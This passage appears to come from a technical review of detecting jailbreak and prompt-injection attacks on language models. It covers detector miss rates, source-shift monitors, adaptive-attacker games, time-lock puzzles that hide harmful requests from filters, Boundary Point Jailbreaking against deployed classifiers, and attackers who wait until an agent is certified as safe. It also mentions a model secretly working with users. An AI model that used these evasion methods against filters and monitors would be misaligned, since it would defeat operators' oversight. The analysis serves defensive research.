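| ProtectAI-v2 | 13.6%; 1.3% | 69.3%; 39.7% | 0.42 |
| Prompt Guard 2, larger | 1.0%; 16.6% | 69.3%; 14.5% | 0.63 |
| Prompt Guard 2, smaller | 8.3%; 19.6% | 96.7%; 2.7% | 0.59 |
| Qwen2.5 | 8.1%; 8.8% | 80.5%; 0.1% | 0.91 |

The detectors had fairly low miss rates on jailbreak prompts, which resemble their training data. But both versions of Prompt Guard 2 flagged more than 16% of the benign prompts in that collection.

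If $p_i$ is the probability of an attack that the detector gives to prompt $i$, and $M$ is the set of missed attacks, then the detector's average confidence that the missed attacks were safe is

$$S = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{i \in M}(1 - p_i).$$

$S$ was at least 0.99 for every detector and every type of attack with enough misses to measure it. An operator who reviewed only prompts with probabilities near 50% would therefore have found almost none of the missed attacks. In tests on two small models, hidden instructions worked about as often when ProtectAI-v2 and the larger Prompt Guard 2 had missed them as when the detectors had caught them.

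Some of this confidence follows from the thresholds. The three dedicated detectors had thresholds between 0.004 and 0.028. A missed attack must score below the threshold, so $S$ had to be at least 0.97. Biswas acknowledges this and reports that the missed attacks' average scores were still 2 to 30 times lower than the threshold.

A review can find missed attacks if the detector ranks them above most benign prompts, even when it gives them probabilities near zero. The three dedicated detectors had AUROCs of 0.42 to 0.63 on the hidden instructions, so their rankings were little better than guessing, or worse. They still missed at least 96% of these attacks after their thresholds were reset on the new benign documents, again for a 1% false-positive rate. Qwen2.5, however, had an AUROC of 0.91, so it ranked most of the attacks above most benign documents even though it gave them tiny probabilities.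 Biswas's case against reviewing uncertain prompts is therefore convincing for the dedicated detectors, but a lower threshold for review could have found many of the attacks that Qwen2.5 missed.

### Is the attack coming from a known source?

Qian and colleagues look for evidence of a new attack method across a series of prompts. Their null hypothesis is that the prompts come from one of $K$ known sources. Their detector, Persist-3, published in October 2026, uses the protected model's activations.

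For each prompt, Persist-3 compresses the activations to at most 32 numbers and measures how far they are from the centre of each known source, allowing for that source's usual spread. It then ranks this distance among the distances of calibration prompts from the same source. The result is one conformal p-value per source, $p_k(x)$, which is small if the prompt would be unusual for source $k$. The evidence against source $k$ is the average over the last ten prompts,

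$$C_{k,t} = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{r=t-9}^{t} -\log p_k(x_r).$$

Persist-3 takes the smallest of these $K$ averages, which belongs to the source that best explains the ten prompts. It raises an alarm when this minimum reaches the threshold three times in a row.

Suppose the last ten prompts each have a p-value of 0.03 against GCG and 0.3 against PAIR, the only known sources. The evidence is 3.5 against GCG and 1.2 against PAIR, so the minimum is 1.2. This is below the threshold of 2.556 used in the main experiment, so there is no alarm. PAIR could have produced these prompts. If the p-values against PAIR were 0.05 instead, the minimum would be 3.0, which is above the threshold. Persist-3 would then raise an alarm if the minimum stayed above the threshold for the next two prompts.

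Requiring three crossings reduces false alarms caused by chance. With evenly spread p-values, a window of ten prompts from a known source would exceed 2.556 only about once in 6,500 times, but a stream of 1,000 prompts contains 991 overlapping windows, so some streams would cross the threshold by chance. Qian and colleagues found that requiring three crossings also improved detection, because it let them use a lower threshold with few false alarms. In tests on short streams, Persist-3 detected 46.7% of unseen sources, compared with 20.7% for a version that needed only one crossing.

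A switch between two known sources can cause a false alarm, because a window that contains prompts from both may fit neither source. But each decision depends on only the last 12 prompts, so the old source has no effect once 12 prompts have come from the new one.

### How many new sources does it find?

The team used eleven attack methods on four models and treated one method at a time as unknown. Each stream had 1,000 prompts and switched to the unknown source halfway through. Persist-3 detected the switch in 45.8% of streams. SR-DKW, an alternative that accumulates evidence over the whole stream, detected it in 64.8%. Neither raised a false alarm in 1,835 streams from a single known source. When the team limited SR-DKW to the last ten prompts, its detection rate fell to 37.7%, so its advantage comes from the evidence in earlier prompts.

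The long memory also makes false alarms more likely on long streams. In a follow-up test, both methods used thresholds that produced almost no false alarms over 40 prompts. Over 1,000 prompts, SR-DKW raised false alarms in 14.8% of streams and Persist-3 in 1.0%. An operator who doesn't know how long a stream will last therefore has a reason to prefer Persist-3, even though it is the weaker detector.

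Sources close to a known one are the hardest to detect. Qian and colleagues measured the margin by which the average evidence against the nearest known source exceeded the threshold. Across the eleven methods, this margin had a correlation of 0.98 with the detection rate. They also prove that if the margin is positive for every known source, the chance of detection approaches 100% as the window grows. The theorem guarantees little for a window of ten prompts. With ten known sources, 100 calibration prompts for each and a margin of 1, it would take a window of about 61 prompts to guarantee a 90% chance of detection.

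Qian and colleagues then added each monitor to an ordinary detector. After an alarm, the combined system escalated every later prompt in the stream for stricter review. The table gives the share of successful attacks that the system intercepted.

| Monitor | With MTK | With Prompt Guard 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 30.4% |
| Persist-3 | 47.1% | 37.4% |
| SR-DKW | 49.7% | 40.0% |

The monitors raised the interception rate by 7 to 10 percentage points and escalated a further 8% to 16% of the prompts in these streams. These figures come from replaying stored attacks on Llama 2, and they assume that every escalation prevents the harmful answer. The interception rate couldn't have fallen, because the monitors can only add escalations. When the team instead averaged the ordinary detectors' scores over ten prompts, they intercepted no additional successful attacks. That comparison used stricter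 limits on false alarms, so it doesn't show that source monitoring is better under the same limits.

The largest obstacle to using Persist-3 is that harmless prompts in live traffic could also trigger the alarm, whereas every prompt in these streams was an attack. An operator could run Persist-3 only on prompts that an ordinary detector has flagged, but then it would never receive the new attacks that the detector misses. It could still detect a new method that the detector catches some of the time, or one that comes from an account already known to send attacks.

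## Can a detector withstand attackers who adapt to it?

New attack methods can get past a detector even if their inventors know nothing about it. Attackers who can study the detector, or send it prompts and see which ones it blocks, can also tailor their prompts to evade it. No known detector stops every such attacker, and several theorems help explain why. But a detector that attackers eventually defeat can still slow them down and make the answers they get less useful.

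### The attacker chooses the alternative

In Neyman and Pearson's theory, the attack distribution stays the same whatever test the statistician picks. An adaptive attacker picks the distribution after seeing the test. Let $\phi(x)$ be 1 if the detector flags prompt $x$ and 0 otherwise, and let $\mathcal{Q}$ contain every distribution the attacker can produce with prompts that still work. The operator's problem is then

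$$\max_{\phi}\;\min_{Q \in \mathcal{Q}}\; \mathbb{E}_{Q}[\phi(x)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{P_0}[\phi(x)] \leq \alpha.$$

A detector's minimum detection rate is its rate against the attack it is worst at detecting. The operator benefits from the fact that an attacker's prompt must still draw a harmful answer from the model, because attackers can't simply make the prompt harmless to get it past the detector.

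In the earlier bell-curve example, suppose the attacker can reword a request to lower its mean score from 2 to 1 or 0, but each rewording makes the model less likely to give a useful answer. The last two columns give the chance that a prompt both passes the detector and works.

| Mean score | Chance that the prompt works | Success at 1% false positives | Success at 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
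| 2 | 50% | 31% | 18% |
| 1 | 30% | 27% | 22% |
| 0 | 5% | 5% | 5% |

At a false-positive rate of 1%, the attacker does best with the original wording and succeeds 31% of the time. If the operator accepts 5% false positives, the attacker would switch to the wording with a mean score of 1 and succeed 22% of the time. An operator who assumed the attacker would keep the original wording might expect 18%.

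*Nonzero-sum Adversarial Hypothesis Testing Games* (Yasodharan and Loiseau, 2019) analyses a game between an attacker and a defender. The attacker picks a distribution from an allowed set and incurs a penalty that depends on the choice. The defender then sees several independent observations from that distribution. The attacker wants a high chance of being missed and a low penalty, while the defender wants to minimise a weighted sum of the two error rates. The paper proves that the game has an equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither side can do better by changing only its own, in which the defender uses likelihood-ratio tests. As the number of observations grows, the errors shrink exponentially, at the same rate as if the attacker always used the distribution with the lowest penalty. This is because, with enough observations, the defender would catch the attacker anyway, so the attacker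 has no reason to accept a much higher penalty for a better disguise.

This is encouraging for operators who watch an account over many prompts, but less relevant when an attacker needs only one answer. The result also assumes that the attacker can't copy the benign distribution exactly, and that one distribution takes less effort than all the others. If no disguise takes any effort, the defender has to prepare for the worst one, as in the formula above. *Asymptotic Nash Equilibrium for the M-ary Sequential Adversarial Hypothesis Testing Game* (2022) reviews other versions of the game in which the attacker can interfere with the benign data too. On a chat service, such an attacker might try to get harmless users blocked.

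### When detection must fail

An adaptive attacker can choose the working distribution closest to benign traffic, so the total variation bound becomes

$$\text{worst-case detection rate} \;\leq\; \alpha + \min_{Q \in \mathcal{Q}} \mathrm{TV}(P_0, Q).$$

To make the distance small, the attacker doesn't need to know anything about the detector. They only have to write like its ordinary users.

A detector can miss attacks even when their distribution is far from that of benign prompts. Suppose an attacker finds one working jailbreak that the detector misses and sends it every time. The attack distribution is then almost as far from benign traffic as possible, but the detection rate is zero. The operator can fix this by adding the prompt to a blocklist, whereas no update can separate attacks from benign prompts that have the same distribution.

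### A hundred tries

Suppose a detector misses 1% of attacks. If an attacker's tries were independent, the chance that at least one of $k$ tries gets through would be

$$1 - 0.99^{k},$$

which is about 10% for ten tries, 63% for 100 and 95% for 300. To keep the chance over 100 tries to 1%, the operator would need a miss rate of about 0.01%.

Real tries aren't independent. Most detectors give the same prompt the same score every time, so resending a blocked prompt achieves nothing. Similar prompts also tend to get similar scores. In an extreme case, 1% of attackers have a method that always gets through and the other 99% never succeed. The detector still misses 1% of attacks, but a randomly chosen attacker has only a 1% chance of success, even after 100 tries. An attacker who notes what the detector blocks can avoid repeating mistakes, which raises the chance of success. If each of 100 tries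 has a 1% chance of success and at most one can succeed, one of them is certain to. A 1% miss rate is therefore compatible with any chance of success between 1% and 100% over 100 tries.

An operator might add random noise to the detector's scores to make it harder for attackers to learn from them. But then a prompt that fails on one try can pass on another. If the detector flags a prompt 90% of the time, independently on each try, the prompt has a 65% chance of getting through at least once in ten tries.

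Limiting the number of tries is simpler. If the operator closes an account after five flagged prompts, an attacker with a 1% chance of success per try has about a 5% chance per account, and 100 tries take about 20 accounts. The limit helps only until the attacker finds a prompt that works, because that prompt will almost certainly keep working until the operator updates the detector.

Attackers can also adapt to detectors that combine evidence from several prompts. Qian and colleagues tested Persist-3, their monitor for new attack methods, on streams that alternated between a known method and an unknown one. When the method changed every 12 prompts, Persist-3 raised an alarm in 45% of the stretches from the unknown method. When it changed every three prompts, that share fell to 8%, although 61% of the streams still triggered at least one alarm. Neither this test nor their theorems cover an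 attacker who sees the monitor's current state and responds to it.

### Why detecting altered images is nearly as hard as classifying them

Researchers who work on image classifiers have dealt with adaptive attackers for longer than those who work on jailbreaks. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2022) proved that detecting adversarial examples (images altered slightly to make a classifier mislabel them) is not much easier than building a classifier that resists them. Many researchers had tried to detect and reject these images because that seemed easier than building a resistant classifier, which is hard.

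Tramèr calls a detector robust at distance $\varepsilon$ for an image $x$ if it labels $x$ correctly and, for every image within distance $\varepsilon$ of $x$, either gives the correct label or rejects the image. From any such detector, one can construct a classifier that always gives a label and is robust at distance $\varepsilon/2$. For a possibly altered image $\hat{x}$, it follows two steps:

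1. If the detector accepts $\hat{x}$, output the detector's label.
2. If the detector rejects $\hat{x}$, search all images within $\varepsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ for one that the detector accepts, and output the label of that image.

Suppose an attacker has moved the original image $x$ by at most $\varepsilon/2$. The search always finds something, because $x$ itself is close enough to $\hat{x}$ and the detector accepts it. If the search finds another image $x'$ instead, then

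$$d(x, x') \leq d(x, \hat{x}) + d(\hat{x}, x') \leq \frac{\varepsilon}{2} + \frac{\varepsilon}{2} = \varepsilon.$$

The detector is robust at distance $\varepsilon$ and has accepted $x'$, so its label for $x'$ must be correct.

Similarly, if an error-correcting code's only valid messages are 000 and 111, a receiver can detect up to two wrong digits but correct only one. Tramèr also proves the reverse, that a classifier robust at $\varepsilon/2$ yields a detector robust at $\varepsilon$.

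The constructed classifier is too slow to use in practice because it has to search all the nearby images. But it needs no more training data than the detector, and Tramèr argues that a lack of data limits robust classifiers more than a lack of computing power does. So if a published detector implies a slow classifier far better than any known one, the detector's reported results are probably overstated.

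Tramèr checked 14 published detectors and found that 12 implied a more robust classifier than the best known. A detector that David Miller and colleagues published in 2019 implied a classifier with 75% accuracy on small photographs, altered by an amount at which the best known classifier reached 30%. The 2017 detector from Grosse and colleagues implied a much smaller improvement on handwritten digits, from 94% to at least 98%.

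Tramèr's explanation is that most of these detectors had been tested only against fixed attacks. Other researchers later broke many of them with stronger attacks. The check can't prove a claim wrong, because a slow classifier might in principle be much better than the fast ones we have. But for methods with mathematically proven robustness, the two tasks are about equally hard. One such detector had 37% robust accuracy on the small photographs, and one such classifier had 39% at half the distance.

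### What carries over to language

The theorem requires a measure of distance between inputs and a limit on how far the attacker can move. The proof would still work if distance were the number of changed characters, but nothing limits a jailbreak to a few edits. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Position* why the limit makes sense only for images. Turning a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog isn't an interesting attack, because the correct label changes too. But a model should never give a harmful answer, however much the prompt has changed, so an attacker can use any text. They add that "harmful" has no formal definition, which makes it hard to state what a robust detector would have to guarantee.

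Published jailbreak detectors generally do much worse against attackers who tune their prompts to evade them than they did in their original evaluations.

Rando and colleagues also point out that strong tests are harder to run on text than on images, because a program can adjust pixels gradually but has to jump between separate words. When they wrote, people still found better jailbreaks than programs did, so a detector could survive an automated attack just because the attack was weak. Automated attacks have improved since then. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes one of them, Boundary Point Jailbreaking, as the strongest universal jailbreak against deployed safeguards.

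### Prompts that no fast filter can recognise

Even if attacks differ clearly from benign prompts, finding the difference may take more computation than the detector has. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that this can happen, assuming that a cryptographic device called a time-lock puzzle exists.

Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and David Wagner introduced these puzzles in 1996. The creator can make a puzzle quickly, but anyone else needs a set amount of computation to solve it, and using many processors at once doesn't help. In their version, the creator picks two secret primes $p$ and $q$ and publishes $n = pq$ and a number $r$. The solution is

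$$r^{2^t} \bmod n,$$

which takes a solver $t$ squarings, one after another. The creator can take a shortcut by dividing $2^t$ by $(p-1)(q-1)$ and using only the remainder as the exponent. With $p = 7$, $q = 11$, $r = 2$ and $t = 10$, a solver squares ten times to reach the answer, 16. The creator divides 1,024 by 60, gets a remainder of 4 and computes $2^4 = 16$. Real puzzles use enormous primes and a very large $t$. Nobody has proved that solvers have no shortcut of their own, so the theorem depends on this assumption.

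The theorem starts from any source $G$ of innocent prompts with enough variety. It states that there is a language model $M'$ and a source $G'$ of attack prompts that make $M'$ give harmful answers, such that every filter $F$ much faster than $M'$ satisfies

$$\big|\,P_{G'}(F \text{ flags the prompt}) - P_{G}(F \text{ flags the prompt})\,\big| \leq \delta$$

for a very small $\delta$. The filter's detection rate is therefore at most its false-positive rate plus $\delta$. This resembles the total variation bound, but it applies only to fast filters. The total variation distance itself is close to 1 here, because a filter with enough time to solve the puzzles could tell the two sources apart.

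In the proof, the puzzle hides a harmful request inside an ordinary-looking prompt. Ball and colleagues design $M'$ to solve the puzzle and then carry out the request. A fast filter can't solve the puzzle or even detect that the prompt contains one.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem proves that undetectable prompts can exist for a model designed to understand them. It doesn't show that any model in use has such prompts, or that they are common among the jailbreaks people write. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the behaviour of $M'$ may seem contrived, but reply that weaknesses in cryptography have often looked artificial until somebody exploited them. They cite a 2016 attack on the digital currency Ethereum that stole over 60 million dollars.

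Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026) add in *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* that an outside body may require filters without having access to the model's internals, and that such filters would have to work for every model. This is a good argument against a regulator that wants one filter to guarantee the safety of models it can't inspect. It is weaker against a developer who knows how the model was made and can test the filter on it.

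The filter also has to be much weaker than the model. Ball and colleagues note that guard models usually are, citing Llama Guard 4, which has about 12 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest chat models. But the theorem requires an even bigger difference. If the model can do $t$ steps of computation, the theorem covers filters limited to fewer than about $t^{\epsilon}$ steps, for some unspecified $\epsilon$ between 0 and 1. If $\epsilon$ were 1/2 and the model could do a trillion steps, the filter would be limited to fewer than about a million. The theorem doesn't cover a guard model that does a hundredth of the main model's work, although such a guard probably couldn't solve the puzzle either.

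An operator could use a filter as capable as the model. Ball and colleagues ask who would then check the filter, and why anyone would still need the untrusted model. But a developer may be able to train a capable model to judge prompts more reliably than it can train one to refuse them, so the filter could still be useful. Ball and colleagues also prove versions of the theorem in which attackers defeat much stronger filters, but in the strongest of these the model and the attacker share a secret key. That would be a serious concern if a model were secretly working with its users, but it has little bearing on ordinary jailbreaks.

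The theorem applies to external filters, so it also doesn't cover activation probes, which read the model's internals. If the model has to work out a hidden request before acting on it, its activations may reveal the request, but the theorem doesn't show that a probe would find it.

In the 2026 version, Ball and colleagues conclude that resources invested in safety must match or exceed those invested in capability. This goes further than the theorem, because the theorem is about the worst possible model and doesn't determine how much filtering a particular model needs. Anthropic's final Constitutional Classifiers, for example, made attacks much harder while using little extra computation.

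### Reading the response instead

A filter that reads the response doesn't need to solve a puzzle in the prompt, because the model has already solved it. But Ball and colleagues prove in a second theorem that, for any model, they can construct another model and a measure of harm such that no efficient filter of this kind can tell the harmful outputs from the original model's outputs, even if the filter runs for longer than the model.

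This theorem applies only when harm is hard to recognise. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that output filters are trivial to build when harmful answers are easy to recognise. Their example of a hard case is a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly excluding certain clients. Clear instructions for making a weapon are much closer to the easy case, since an expert can recognise them without seeing the consequences.

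A response filter can work well when it has a short, exact list of what to look for. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), attackers used prompt injection to try to make a model reveal secret values. A filter that searched each response for those values let none through in 15,000 attacks, while every other defence tested eventually failed. No persuasive prompt could change how the filter compared text. Harmful advice can take too many forms to list, so a jailbreak detector needs a classifier, and attackers can look for its mistakes.

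### How much work evasion takes

If attackers can usually get past a detector eventually, the time it takes them is a useful measure of the detector. Cunningham and colleagues recorded this time in their paid tests of Constitutional Classifiers. For the rebuilt 2025 design, participants found four jailbreaks that answered all the test questions in enough detail, and reported taking 27 hours on average. They found one such jailbreak for the exchange classifier, after 100 hours. For the first cascade, they took 33 hours on average to find high-risk vulnerabilities, which answer most of the questions.

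These times understate the expected effort because they leave out everyone who tried and failed. Participants spent more than 1,700 hours in total and found only one high-risk vulnerability in the final system. But only the first attacker has to do the work. If somebody spends 100 hours on a jailbreak and shares it with 1,000 people, that averages six minutes of work per person. Making jailbreaks hard to discover helps the operator most if the operator also finds and blocks shared jailbreaks quickly.

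A test of this kind can't measure what attackers save for later. Singh (2026), in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, studies an attacker who can interfere with an AI agent but does nothing until an evaluator has certified it as safe. Suppose the agent then performs $H$ tasks without supervision. If the attack raises the failure rate from $p$ to $v$, and the evaluator certifies an agent that nobody has attacked with probability $1-\gamma$, the attacker causes

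$$H\,(v-p)\,(1-\gamma)$$

extra failures on average. With 40 tasks, failure rates of 22.5% and 90%, and a 95% chance of certification, that is about 26 failures. A better statistical test doesn't help, because the agent behaves exactly as it would without an attacker until the test is over.

In one of Singh's experiments, monitoring after certification reduced security violations from 12.00 to 3.81 per 24 tasks, even though the attacker could see the monitor's rule and its running score. The monitor could permanently withdraw an agent's permission to act, so the agents also carried out fewer tasks. Singh's experiments cover agents and simulated robots, but someone who finds a jailbreak during a paid test could likewise hold it back until the test ends.

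### Does a jailbreak make the model less capable?

Evasion can also make the model's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues tested two attacks on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% correctly, but only 32.3% under the first attack and 49% under the second. Each question has four options, so guessing would give 25%. The first attack removed about 85% of the model's advantage over guessing, and the second about half. Given this difference, Cunningham and colleagues warned that attackers could probably find methods that reduce accuracy less.

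Later results support the warning. Zhu and colleagues, also at Anthropic, tested 28 jailbreaks on five sets of science questions. They tried ten ways of asking for each answer and kept the best result, as a determined attacker might. On average, jailbreaks reduced Claude Haiku 4.5's score by 33.1% from its normal level, but reduced the much stronger Opus 4.6's by only 7.7% when it could think for as long as possible. Jailbroken Opus 4.6 still did better on every set of questions than the older Sonnet 4.5 did without a jailbreak. Much of the difference between models arose because stronger ones can understand complicated disguises that confuse weaker ones.

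Boundary Point Jailbreaking did even less damage to the models' answers. On three models that Anthropic protects with Constitutional Classifiers, it got 92% to 100% of harmful exchanges past the deployed classifier and lowered the models' scores by less than 5%. The evasion rates are rough because they come from only 25 harmful biology requests, but they are far too high to be due to chance against a classifier that stops most attacks. Zhu and colleagues also found that versions of the attack that evaded the classifier better, as measured by lower classifier scores, did no more damage to the answers.

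Given these results, the earlier losses are a poor basis for a safety argument, and Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to rely on them for their most capable models. The losses may still matter for harder tasks. Across all the models, jailbreaks reduced scores by 21.8% on GPQA Diamond, which requires a lot of reasoning, and by 12.0% on a biology test that mostly requires recall. In a preliminary experiment with an agent task, some of the same jailbreaks reduced performance by 40% on average, even for a version of Opus 4.6 trained without refusals.
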